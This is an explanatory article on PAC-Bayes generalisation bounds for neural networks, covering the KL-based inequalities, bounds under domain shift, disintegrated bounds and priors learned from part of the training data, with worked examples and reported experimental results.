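# PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks: multiplicative, additive and importance-weighted forms

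## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and why it comes in three forms

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the error rate, on new data, of a classifier whose parameters are drawn at random from a learned probability distribution. The limit holds with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%, and its basic version needs no data beyond the training set. PAC-Bayes bounds are part of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples work on new ones. They matter for neural networks because most older bounds are too loose to be useful when a network has more weights than training examples.

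### Risk and a first bound

The *risk* of a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "healthy" and "diseased" is the probability that it errs on a new image. We can't compute the risk because we don't know the full distribution of images and their true labels, so we estimate it with the *empirical risk*, the error rate on a sample of m labelled images. If we choose the classifier before seeing the sample, its empirical risk equals its risk on average. A trained network's empirical risk on its training images is usually lower than its risk, because training searches for weights that do well on those images. Large networks often reach an empirical risk of zero, and from that alone we can learn very little about their risk.

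A generalisation bound limits how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. In *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, Guedj (2019) explains that "probably" means the bound holds with high probability, and "approximately correct" means it approaches the best value as data accumulate. The confidence parameter δ is the probability of failure that the practitioner accepts, taken over random draws of the sample. With δ = 0.05, the risk exceeds the bound for up to one in twenty possible samples, and the practitioner cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

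Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works through an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 labelled examples, in which the best classifier errs on 26% of the examples. For a finite set of M classifiers and m examples, a classical upper bound on the risk, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is the empirical risk plus √(ln(M/δ)/(2m)). With M = 100, δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the added margin is 0.062, so with probability at least 95%, this classifier errs on at most 32.2% of new cases. With a single classifier, the margin would have been 0.039. The margin is larger with 100 classifiers because the best one is chosen using the same examples that measure its error.

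### Why counting fails for networks

The same formula gives useless bounds for networks. Alquier considers one with a single hidden layer of 100 units, greyscale inputs of 100 by 100 pixels, and weights that can only be +1 or −1. That makes 1,000,100 weights and 2^1,000,100 possible networks. If one of them classifies 10,000 training images without an error, the formula bounds its risk at about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently from raising 2/δ, where the formula has 2, to the power of the number of weights.) An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the literature calls a bound of 1 or more *vacuous*. This network would need about 350,000 training images to bring the bound below 1, and about 1.4 million to bring it below 0.5, the error rate of guessing at random between two classes.

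Real networks have continuous weights, so there are infinitely many possible networks and ln M needs a replacement. The classical one is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that for a broad class of networks with p weights in l layers, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to p·l·log(p/l). The margin in a VC bound is roughly √(VC dimension/m), so this bound too is typically vacuous for a network with more weights than training examples.

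### Prior, posterior and KL

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of classifiers with a measure of how far training moved from a prior distribution over network weights. The practitioner chooses this *prior*, π, which must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound, and a *posterior* distribution, ρ, which may depend on all the data. For a neural network, ρ typically adds small random perturbations to the trained weights. The *random classifier*, which most papers call the Gibbs classifier, draws fresh weights from ρ for each prediction. The bound limits its risk, which is the average risk of networks drawn from ρ.

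The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior ρ is from the prior π. It is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over networks h drawn from the posterior. It is zero when the two coincide and grows as the posterior concentrates on networks that were improbable under the prior. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

The gain over counting is visible with a finite set of M networks. If the prior spreads evenly over the set and the posterior sits on a single network, KL is ln M and the bound is roughly the counting bound. If the posterior spreads evenly over half of the networks, KL is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large M is. In Alquier's example, a posterior that covers one network in every million has a KL of 13.8 nats, and with 10,000 images the margin is around 0.03. But the networks in that posterior must also classify well. With an uninformed prior they generally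 won't, since the weights of a deep network end up far from any such prior after only a few passes through the data, as Breitholtz and Johansson observe. The difficulty is therefore finding a posterior that is accurate and still close to the prior, rather than the size of the network. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) likewise states that a network whose posterior stays near its prior should not be prone to overfitting.

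The word "Bayes" is a little misleading here. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) describes the aim as combining a prior that can carry knowledge about the problem, as in Bayesian statistics, with a guarantee that holds whether or not the prior is true. A bad prior makes the bound large but never invalid. The posterior doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule, as *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) stresses; the prior is an analytical device, and the learning algorithm may ignore it. The bound also holds for all posteriors at once, so the guarantee remains valid if one searches for the posterior with the lowest bound.

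The guarantee, here and in everything that follows, concerns the random classifier, but most people deploy a fixed network. A weaker guarantee holds for the majority vote, which outputs the label predicted by most of the posterior. Whenever the vote errs in a two-class problem, at least half of the posterior errs with it, so the vote's risk is at most twice that of the random classifier. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to justify working with the random classifier. The factor of two loosens the bound considerably, turning 0.3 into 0.6.

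### Where the theory came from

*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the first analysis of this kind. Its bound depended on the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of classifiers consistent with the training data. Shawe-Taylor later noted, in the slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, that it still depended on the number of dimensions. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) gave bounds for an arbitrary prior. The simplest covers a countable list of classifiers and replaces ln M with ln(1/π(h)), so a classifier that is probable under the prior gets a tighter bound. The journal version (McAllester, 1999) presents the theorems as an alternative to the VC dimension. Networks need a version for continuous weights, and Alquier traces the first bound for general sets of classifiers to *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*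 (McAllester, 1999).

The theory remained a specialist subject until 2017, when, in Alquier's account, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for practical neural networks. These bounds were not yet tight, but they made PAC-Bayes far more popular. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) ranks PAC-Bayes among the most promising of half a dozen frameworks for explaining why networks with so many weights generalise.

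### When deployment data differ

Everything so far assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training sample. Suppose instead that one hospital trains a network on its own labelled X-rays and a second hospital wants to use it. Breitholtz and Johansson describe this as a kind of task where machine learning often fails. The second hospital has plenty of images but no labels, because labelling takes radiologists' time. The first hospital's distribution of images and labels is the *source*, S, and the second hospital's is the *target*, T. The available data are m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target examples, a setting called unsupervised domain adaptation.

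If the second hospital had a few thousand labels of its own, it would do better to measure the error rate directly than to rely on a bound. Even when training and deployment data match, the best bounds for networks are significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out test set, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). Without target labels, the hospital can't measure the error rate directly, so it needs a bound on the target risk that it can compute from source labels and target images. No such bound exists without assumptions about how source and target relate, usually covariate shift and overlap.

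*Covariate shift* means that the distribution of inputs differs between source and target, while the distribution of the label given the input is the same in both. The second hospital may see older patients and more severe lung disease, but an image that indicates disease with probability 0.8 at the first hospital must indicate it with the same probability at the second. This assumption fails if radiologists at one hospital record doubtful findings as positive and those at the other record them as negative. Breitholtz and Johansson call it a strong assumption and add that nobody can verify it statistically. Verifying it would require labels from the target sample, which has none.

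*Overlap* means that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. It fails if the second hospital treats children and the first never has. The source sample then contains no evidence about errors on children's X-rays, so the network's error rate on them could be anything.

Under these two assumptions, the source labels are in principle enough to estimate the target risk. The estimate uses the *density ratio* w(x), which is how many times more likely an input x is in the target than in the source. If a certain kind of image makes up 5% of the first hospital's images and 30% of the second's, w is 6 for images of that kind. β is the largest value of w. In practice one has to estimate both w and β, which is a separate problem.

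### The three forms

A bound for this setting has to cover both the gap between the source sample and the source distribution and the gap between the source distribution and the target. Breitholtz and Johansson sort the published bounds by how they combine the terms for these gaps. Three forms are used for neural networks.

- In the multiplicative form, a measure of the shift multiplies both the source error and the complexity term, which is the part of the bound that contains KL.
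- In the additive form, a measure of the shift is one more term in the sum, next to the source error and the complexity term.
- In the importance-weighted form, each source example counts in proportion to its density ratio, so an error on an image with w = 6 counts six times.

Germain and colleagues first introduced the multiplicative and additive forms in separate conference papers. Breitholtz and Johansson built the importance-weighted form by putting importance weights into a standard PAC-Bayes bound.

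The choice is this narrow because so few bounds can be computed for a real network. Breitholtz and Johansson went through 25 published bounds for domain adaptation, 22 additive and 3 multiplicative, and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound. Many of the bounds contain a worst case over every network of a given architecture, which is intractable. Others contain the joint error of the best possible classifier on both distributions, which nobody can estimate without target labels. The additive PAC-Bayes bound also has a label-dependent term, and Breitholtz and Johansson kept it in their comparison for completeness.

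The word "multiplicative" has two meanings in this literature. In domain adaptation, a bound is multiplicative if its measure of the shift between training and deployment data scales the other terms. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses "multiplicative factor" for a constant in front of the empirical risk, in bounds where training and deployment data match. Many PAC-Bayes bounds have such a constant, including the additive form, which is therefore multiplicative in this second sense.

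### The order of work

Computing any of the three forms for a trained network takes the same steps.

1. Choose the distributions over weights. Both are usually Gaussian, with the posterior centred on the trained weights and the prior centred on weights that owe nothing to the evaluation data.
2. Compute the basic bound for the source distribution, from the random classifier's empirical risk, KL, m and δ. If this value is already vacuous, a shift will hardly rescue it.
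3. Measure the shift, through the density ratio or through how the random classifier behaves on the unlabelled target inputs.
4. Choose a form, according to which assumptions are credible and which terms the data allow one to estimate.
5. Tune the bound's free constants. Trying several settings and keeping the best uses up some of the confidence, so δ has to be split among them.
6. Judge the result against 1, against the 0.5 of a coin toss in a two-class problem, and, in experiments where target labels exist, against the true target error.

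## Computing the bound when training and deployment data match

Suppose a hospital has trained a network on m = 10,000 of its own labelled X-rays and will use it on new images from the same distribution. It accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails (δ = 0.05). The random classifier errs on 2% of the training images. We still need to measure how far training moved the weights and choose an inequality that turns these numbers into a limit on the risk.

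### Gaussians around the initial and trained weights

The posterior is a Gaussian around the trained weights, and the prior can be a Gaussian around the initial ones, as Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, since those are random numbers drawn before training. If both Gaussians have the same standard deviation σ on every weight, the KL divergence has a simple formula:

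KL = ‖trained weights − initial weights‖² / (2σ²)

The numerator is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. With σ = 0.03, a distance of 0.3 gives 0.09/0.0018 = 50 nats, and a distance of 3 gives 5,000 nats.

In a network with a million weights, a distance of 3 means that a typical weight moved by 0.003, a tenth of the noise that the posterior adds. Each weight contributes only about 0.005 nats to the KL divergence, but together they contribute about 5,000.

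The two standard deviations may also differ. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the general formula, in which each weight contributes

½ · [ln(σ₀²/σ₁²) + (change in the weight)²/σ₀² + σ₁²/σ₀² − 1]

with σ₀ for the prior and σ₁ for the posterior. If σ₁ is 10% below σ₀ on each of a million weights, KL is already about 10,400 nats before any weight has moved. It therefore makes sense to start the posterior at the prior, σ included, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues do, and to let training change σ₁ only where that pays.

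### Three inequalities

Write r for the empirical risk of the random classifier, R for its risk, and K for the complexity per example:

K = (KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

For the hospital, ln(2√m/δ) is 8.3. K is therefore 0.0058 if KL is 50, and 0.50 if KL is 5,000.

The square-root form is the easiest to read:

R ≤ r + √(K/2)

It limits the hospital's risk to 0.074 in the first case and 0.520 in the second.

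McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, gives a linear form. With a constant γ between 0 and 1, it is equivalent to

R ≤ r/γ + (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

A γ near 1 leaves the empirical risk almost unscaled but inflates the complexity term, and lowering γ below 0.5 increases both terms. The practitioner must fix γ before seeing the sample. To allow some choice, McAllester lists k values in advance, computes the bound for each, keeps the smallest, and replaces 1/δ with k/δ. Using ten values adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to ln(1/δ). If the hospital tries 0.5, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, the best value for KL = 50 is 0.75, which gives a bound of 0.041. For KL = 5,000 the best value is 0.5, and the bound is 1.04, which is vacuous.

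The linear form is attractive because empirical risk and KL enter as a plain sum. McAllester gives the posterior that minimises the bound, which multiplies each network's prior probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its number of training errors, then rescales the result. The rescaling constant is an average over all possible networks, which is impractical to compute for neural networks, so people use the best Gaussian instead.

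The third inequality compares r and R through the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with probability r of heads and the other with probability R:

kl(r‖R) = r·ln(r/R) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)) ≤ K

R is unknown, so the bound is the largest R that satisfies the inequality. There is no formula for it, but kl(r‖R) increases as R rises above r, so bisection finds it quickly. For the hospital, the bound is 0.039 when KL = 50 and 0.448 when KL = 5,000. John Langford and Matthias Seeger derived this form in 2001, and Andreas Maurer sharpened it in 2004. Alquier reports that, apart from the ln(2√m) term, no other way of comparing r and R seems to give a smaller bound on average, so there is little reason to use another form when evaluating a bound.

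### Why the inequalities hold

The proof combines concentration with a change of measure, and it shows why the prior must not depend on the sample while the posterior may. The shortest version, which Alquier takes from Olivier Catoni, is as follows.

If a network h is chosen independently of the data, its errors on the m examples are independent, so its empirical risk r(h) rarely falls far below its risk R(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) over all possible samples is at most exp(λ²/(8m)) for any λ > 0.

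Now average over networks drawn from the prior as well. Because the prior ignores the sample, one may average over networks first and over samples second. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample is one for which

average under π of exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) ≤ exp(λ²/(8m)) / δ

The posterior has not appeared yet. The change of measure brings it in. For any function f of the network and any posterior ρ,

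average of f under ρ ≤ KL + ln(average of exp(f) under π)

This holds because averaging exp(f) under π is the same as averaging (π/ρ)·exp(f) under ρ, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Putting λ(R(h) − r(h)) in place of f gives

R ≤ r + λ/(8m) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ

The proof accounts for the randomness of the sample before it introduces ρ, so the result holds for every posterior at once. The best λ would turn the last two terms into √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2m)), which is very nearly the square-root form. But that λ depends on KL, and therefore on the data, so it can't be fixed in advance. The square-root form avoids choosing λ, in effect by adding ln(2√m) to K. The linear and coin-flip forms come from the same argument with a sharper concentration inequality than Hoeffding's.

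### Closed forms and where each is tightest

Training a network to have a small bound requires the bound's gradient, which is convenient to compute from a formula. Several formulas approximate the coin-flip form from above. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) compares three existing ones and adds two. The table applies them to the hospital's network, with r = 0.02.

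| Form | Limit on R | KL = 50 | KL = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | r + √(K/2) | 0.074 | 0.520 |
| Quadratic | (√(r + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 0.042 | 1.04 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | r + 2K + √(2rK) | 0.047 | 1.16 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin (new) | r + K + √(2rK) | 0.041 | 0.662 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker (new) | the quadratic form with K(1 − r) for K | 0.042 | 1.02 |
| Linear, best of ten constants | r/γ + (KL + ln(10/δ))/(2γ(1 − γ)m) | 0.041 | 1.04 |
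| Coin flip, solved numerically | largest R with kl(r‖R) ≤ K | 0.039 | 0.448 |

García-Pérez and colleagues prove that their refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form improves everywhere on the older Tolstikhin–Seldin form, and that their tighter refined Pinsker form improves everywhere on the older quadratic form. For any values of r and K, the tightest formula is one of three. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form is tightest when both r and K are small. The tighter refined Pinsker form is tightest when r is large. For example, with r = 0.8 and K = 0.01 it gives 0.859, against 0.871 for the square-root form. The older square-root form is tightest in the large region between.

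This is because the margin of the square-root form does not depend on r, while the main part of the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin margin, √(2rK), shrinks with r. At r = 0 only K is left, and K falls like 1/m instead of 1/√m, apart from the logarithm. With KL = 50 and no training errors, the hospital's margin would be 0.006 instead of 0.054. Alquier stresses this for neural networks, whose empirical risk is often zero.

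### Estimating the random classifier's error

The hospital cannot know exactly that the random classifier errs on 2% of the training images, because that figure is an average over infinitely many networks. One estimates it by drawing N weight vectors from the posterior, running each network on the training images, and averaging the error rates. A strict certificate has to allow for an unlucky draw. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use a correction from Langford and Rich Caruana, which applies the coin-flip inequality a second time. If r̂ is the average over the N networks, then with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

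kl(r̂‖r) ≤ ln(2/δ′) / N

The largest r that satisfies this goes into the main bound, which then has a total failure probability of δ + δ′.

The final bound depends heavily on the number of networks sampled. Suppose the sampled networks misclassify 2% of the images on average, KL is 50, and δ′ is 0.01. With N = 150,000, as in both Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and García-Pérez and colleagues, the correction raises r from 0.020 to 0.0212 and the final bound from 0.039 to 0.041. The final bound is 0.062 with 1,000 networks and 0.74 with five.

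Five draws may still give a good estimate, because networks from a narrow posterior tend to have similar error rates. But the correction must also cover the case where a sizeable share of the posterior's networks fail badly and none of them was drawn. A bound computed from five draws without the correction may well be close to the certificate's value, but it carries no guarantee. Getting the guarantee takes computing time, since running 150,000 networks on 10,000 images requires 1.5 billion predictions.

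### Surrogate losses and the choice of σ

Ordinary training tends to end far from the prior, so one can instead minimise the bound itself by gradient descent. Each step adds random noise to the weights, computes the loss of the perturbed network, and adjusts the centre and width of the posterior.

The error rate has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train with the cross-entropy instead, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so to get a loss between 0 and 1, as the inequalities require, they treat any probability below 0.00001 as 0.00001 and divide the loss by ln(100,000), or 11.5. Bounds for unbounded losses exist, but Zhang and colleagues found that two of them stayed above 5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where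 an untrained network has a loss of 2.3.

Training with a stand-in loss, or *surrogate*, gives errors too little weight relative to KL. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1 has an error rate of 0.9, but its rescaled cross-entropy is only 2.3/11.5 = 0.2. Scaling down the KL term during training can compensate. The certificate remains valid because it holds for every posterior and is computed after training from the actual error rate and the unmodified KL.

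Choosing σ also involves a trade-off. For a distance of 3, doubling σ from 0.03 to 0.06 cuts KL from 5,000 to 1,250, but the sampled networks become noisier and err more often. If their error rate rises from 2% to 10%, the coin-flip bound still falls from 0.448 to 0.310, so the best bound can belong to a clearly worse classifier. Alquier points out that gradient descent tends to end in flat regions, where noise in the weights hardly changes the error, which makes it possible to use a reasonably large σ.

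Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven values of σ between 0.005 and 0.1. Larger values made training unstable, and smaller ones kept the posterior from exploring the weight space. Using the bound to choose σ uses up some of δ, but the effect is small. They calculated that even 42 million combinations of settings would add only ln(42,000,000)/30,000, about 0.0006, to K when 30,000 examples are available for evaluating the bound.

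### What the 2025 experiments achieved

García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks using the quadratic form, their refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form and the coin-flip form as objectives. They could train on the coin-flip form because the solution of kl(r‖R) = K has an explicit gradient, even though it has no explicit formula. They centred the prior on random initial weights, with σ between 0.02 and 0.08. Their certificates use δ = 0.025.

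The first test was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a fully connected network of 600 units per hidden layer. Training on the cross-entropy surrogate gave these results:

| Training objective | Bound on the risk | Random classifier, test error | Mean weights, test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.292 | 0.141 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.335 | 0.163 | 0.096 |
| Coin flip | 0.356 | 0.197 | 0.110 |

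The coin-flip objective is the tightest of the three, yet it gave a worse bound than the refined form, which is an approximation. García-Pérez and colleagues suggest that their refined form happens to underweight KL, which partly cancels the distortion from the surrogate loss. When they estimated during training how the error rate relates to the cross-entropy and corrected the gradient accordingly, the bounds fell in the expected order, with 0.345 for the quadratic form, 0.329 for the refined form and 0.325 for the coin-flip form. When they also tuned a factor in front of KL, all three reached 0.315.

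So the choice of formula matters much less than the weight on KL. The 0.315 is no advance on earlier work, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported 0.3155 for the same kind of network with the quadratic objective and a similar prior. It is also far from the error rate of such a network trained in the ordinary way, which is about 1.5% on the test digits.

CIFAR-10 is harder. Here García-Pérez and colleagues used small convolutional networks and the corrected objectives.

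| Network | Weights | Quadratic | Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 9,946 | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| 4 layers | 315,722 | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.758 |
| 5 layers | 12,266 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error rate, so these bounds carry some information, though not much. In the failed runs, the posterior stayed at the prior and the KL was zero, because any move would have raised the KL term by more than it lowered the error term. The same happened with larger networks.

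García-Pérez and colleagues wrongly call these the first non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 for neural networks. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) had already reported a bound of 58.2% with a prior that used no data, and cited 89.9% as the best earlier result. The 58.2% bound is almost 16 percentage points lower than García-Pérez and colleagues' best. The 2022 paper also reported a bound of 16.6% with a prior learned from part of the data, but García-Pérez and colleagues deliberately leave such priors aside.

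The 2022 bounds use compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) explains that any compression scheme implicitly defines a prior in which networks with shorter codes are more probable. A network with a code of b bits has a prior probability of about 2^−b, so a posterior that puts all its probability on this network has a KL of about b·ln 2. For a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes, the KL is about 5,500 nats, regardless of how many weights it has.

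García-Pérez and colleagues attribute their weak CIFAR-10 results to the KL divergence growing with the number of weights, and doubt that PAC-Bayes in its current state can explain why deep learning works. The compression results suggest that at least part of the problem is putting a separate Gaussian on every weight.

### What it costs to certify one fixed network

In the MNIST experiments, the network with the mean weights made at most about half as many test errors as the random classifier, but the bound does not cover that network. *Disintegrated* bounds come closer to covering it, because they hold for a single network drawn once from the posterior, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw.

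Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, prove one that replaces KL with the Rényi divergence of order 2. For Gaussians of equal σ this is ‖distance‖²/σ², exactly twice KL. With one prior, the bound reads

kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (2·KL + ln(16√m/δ³)) / m

For the hospital, the logarithm is 16.4 instead of 8.3. If the drawn network also misclassifies 2% of the training images, its risk is at most 0.049 for KL = 50 and 0.67 for KL = 5,000, compared with 0.039 and 0.448 for the random classifier. However, only one network has to be evaluated, and no correction for sampling is needed.

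An earlier disintegrated bound, by Omar Rivasplata and colleagues, has a smaller penalty in theory. It replaces KL with ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) for the network actually drawn, which equals KL on average and has a standard deviation of √(2·KL), or 10 nats for KL = 50 and 100 nats for KL = 5,000. The other logarithmic term is the same as in K, so for a typical draw, certifying one network adds almost nothing to the bound.

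Viallard and colleagues nevertheless got better results with their own bound when they trained networks to minimise each one. It was the tightest in 20 of 24 settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST with the higher learning rate and the smallest σ, it gave 0.109, while the three rivals gave between 0.83 and 0.99. They attribute the difference to noise from the draw, which enters the rival objectives and destabilises training. This explanation concerns which bound to minimise, so a practitioner who has trained the posterior by other means can still use Rivasplata's bound to evaluate the result.

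Their other comparison, with the bound for the random classifier, should be read with caution because they sampled only 400 networks. On MNIST with the lower learning rate and the largest σ, they report bounds of 0.019 for the single network and 0.045 for the random classifier. At δ = 0.05, the correction for 400 draws alone raises an empirical risk of 0.014 to about 0.039, so most of the gap comes from sampling. They note that more draws would tighten the bound.

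Disintegrated bounds have two restrictions. They hold only for the posterior that a training procedure, fixed in advance, produces from the sample, not for all posteriors at once. They also cover a single draw from that posterior, so a hospital that draws ten networks and keeps the best has to divide δ by ten. The mean weights, with no noise added, still have no certificate of this kind.

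## Learning the prior from part of the training data

A prior centred on random initial weights uses no information about the data, so it can be far from where training ends. For the hospital's network the KL was 5,000 nats, which gave a bound of 0.448 for a classifier with 2% training error. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that a small KL requires a prior that in effect predicts the posterior. One way to get such a prior is to train on some of the examples, centre the prior on the resulting weights, and evaluate the bound on the remaining examples.

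Suppose the hospital uses 5,000 of its 10,000 images to place the prior. Finishing the training on all 10,000 might then move the weights by another 0.3 instead of 3, giving a KL of 50 nats. With the 5,000 remaining examples, the coin-flip form gives a bound of 0.049, compared with 0.039 if all 10,000 were available. Giving up half the examples therefore raises the bound by 0.01, while the better prior lowers it by 0.4.

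### The procedure

Let N be the number of labelled training examples and α the fraction that goes to the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson follow these steps, which they take from Dziugaite and colleagues:

1. Choose α and split the examples at random into αN prior examples and m = (1 − α)N evaluation examples.
2. Start from random weights and train briefly on the prior examples alone. Breitholtz and Johansson make one pass through them (one epoch). The resulting weights are the prior mean.
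3. Continue from there on all N examples until a stopping rule applies, in their case after five epochs. These weights are the posterior mean.
4. Put a Gaussian around each mean and compute KL from the distance between them.
5. Estimate the random classifier's error on the m evaluation examples only, and put that error, KL and m into the chosen inequality.

All N examples train the posterior, but the empirical risk and m exclude the examples used to learn the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson needed this split because all four shift bounds they computed were vacuous without it.

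Other versions train the prior for much longer. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained it on half the data for up to 100 epochs, and then minimised a bound to get the posterior. They found that the prior overfits easily, so they trained it with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. The posterior did not overfit even after 1,000 epochs, because the KL term keeps it close to the prior.

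### Why the split is valid, and what breaks it

The basic bound requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. After a split, the relevant sample is the m evaluation examples. Given the prior examples, the prior is fixed, and the evaluation examples are still independent draws from the source. The bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the prior examples are, and the posterior may depend on all N examples.

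The most obvious ways to break this rule are to compute the empirical risk on all N examples or to divide by N instead of m. Leaks from the evaluation set into the prior are harder to notice. If the hospital has several X-rays of some patients, it should split the data by patient, since otherwise the prior may have learned from an image nearly identical to one in the evaluation set. Choosing the prior's training time by its error on the evaluation examples is also a leak, unless the bound accounts for the choice as described below. Strictly speaking, even standardising the pixels with averages over all training images lets the evaluation data influence the prior, although a few such numbers can hardly matter.

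### From an approximation to a better prior

Researchers studied learned priors before using them in deep networks. In 2003 John Langford and Avrim Blum asked which prior makes the bound smallest on average for a given training method. For the linear form, this prior is the average of the posteriors that the method would produce over all possible samples. Nobody can compute this *oracle prior*, because it depends on the unknown distribution. In *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2007), Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor estimated it from data and included a penalty in the bound for the estimation error. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues published a longer treatment for kernel methods in 2012.

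Dziugaite and colleagues showed that a prior learned from part of the training data can give a tighter bound than the oracle prior. Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples, in which 1,000 input dimensions contain only noise. The learning rate shrinks with each example, so the early examples have the most influence on the final weights. With the oracle prior, the expected bound is at least 1.1, which is vacuous. If the prior may also depend on the first 24 examples, the expected bound is at most about 0.15, even though only 76 examples remain to evaluate it. Most of the noise in the final weights comes from the early examples, and this noise does not add to the KL term when the prior depends on those examples.

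Using some examples to learn the prior helps if it lowers the expected KL *per evaluation example* by enough to outweigh both the effect of spreading the ln(1/δ) term over fewer examples and any increase in the error rate on the remaining examples. With a random split, that increase is zero on average.

### The experiments of Dziugaite and colleagues

The experiments covered three datasets and three kinds of network:

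- MNIST with a fully connected network of two hidden layers of 600 units (837,610 weights);
- MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network (431,080 weights);
- CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a residual network, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some layers (269,722 weights).

All bounds use δ = 0.05.

To place the prior close to the posterior, Dziugaite and colleagues trained the network twice from the same random weights and with the same data order. The runs are identical for the first αN examples. One run then continues on those examples alone, while the other goes through all the data until its training error falls below a set level. The prior mean is the point on the first run, among a fixed list of stopping times, that is closest to the end of the second. The two runs end up fairly close together, so Dziugaite and colleagues infer that most of the randomness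 in training arises at the start.

They measured the squared distance between the prior and posterior means divided by m, which determines the KL part of the bound when σ is fixed. By this measure, the best α was between 0 and 0.1 for LeNet-5 on both datasets and above 0.2 for the fully connected network. They then added fresh images from the same distribution to the prior run, to approximate the best possible prior mean for each α. This helped at small α, but at α = 0.4 and above the prior run did as well without the extra images.

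For networks trained in the ordinary way, with the posterior centred on the final weights, the best bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound. The best α was above zero in all three settings tested. The bounds became looser with longer training, as the weights moved in ways the prior did not predict.

Minimising the bound from a learned prior worked much better. On MNIST, raising α from 0 to 0.7 reduced the fully connected network's test error from 0.116 to 0.022 and its bound from 0.303 to 0.031. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 reached an error of about 0.20 with a bound of about 0.23, compared with an error of about 0.16 under ordinary training. For all the networks, errors and bounds fell steeply as α increased, up to about 0.9.

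A 2019 preprint by Omar Rivasplata and two co-authors reported a bound of 0.023 for this network with a random prior. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with them, and obtained 0.303 at α = 0. This settles the discrepancy, because it agrees with the 0.3155 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who include Rivasplata, later published. With a prior learned on half the data, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' bound falls to 0.0279.

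### How much data to give the prior

A larger α gives a better prior but leaves fewer evaluation examples, and beyond some point the loss of examples outweighs the better prior. Suppose the posterior equals the prior, so that KL is zero, and errs on 2% of the evaluation examples. The coin-flip form at δ = 0.05 still gives an error bound of 0.029 with 5,000 evaluation examples, 0.042 with 1,000, and 0.11 with 100.

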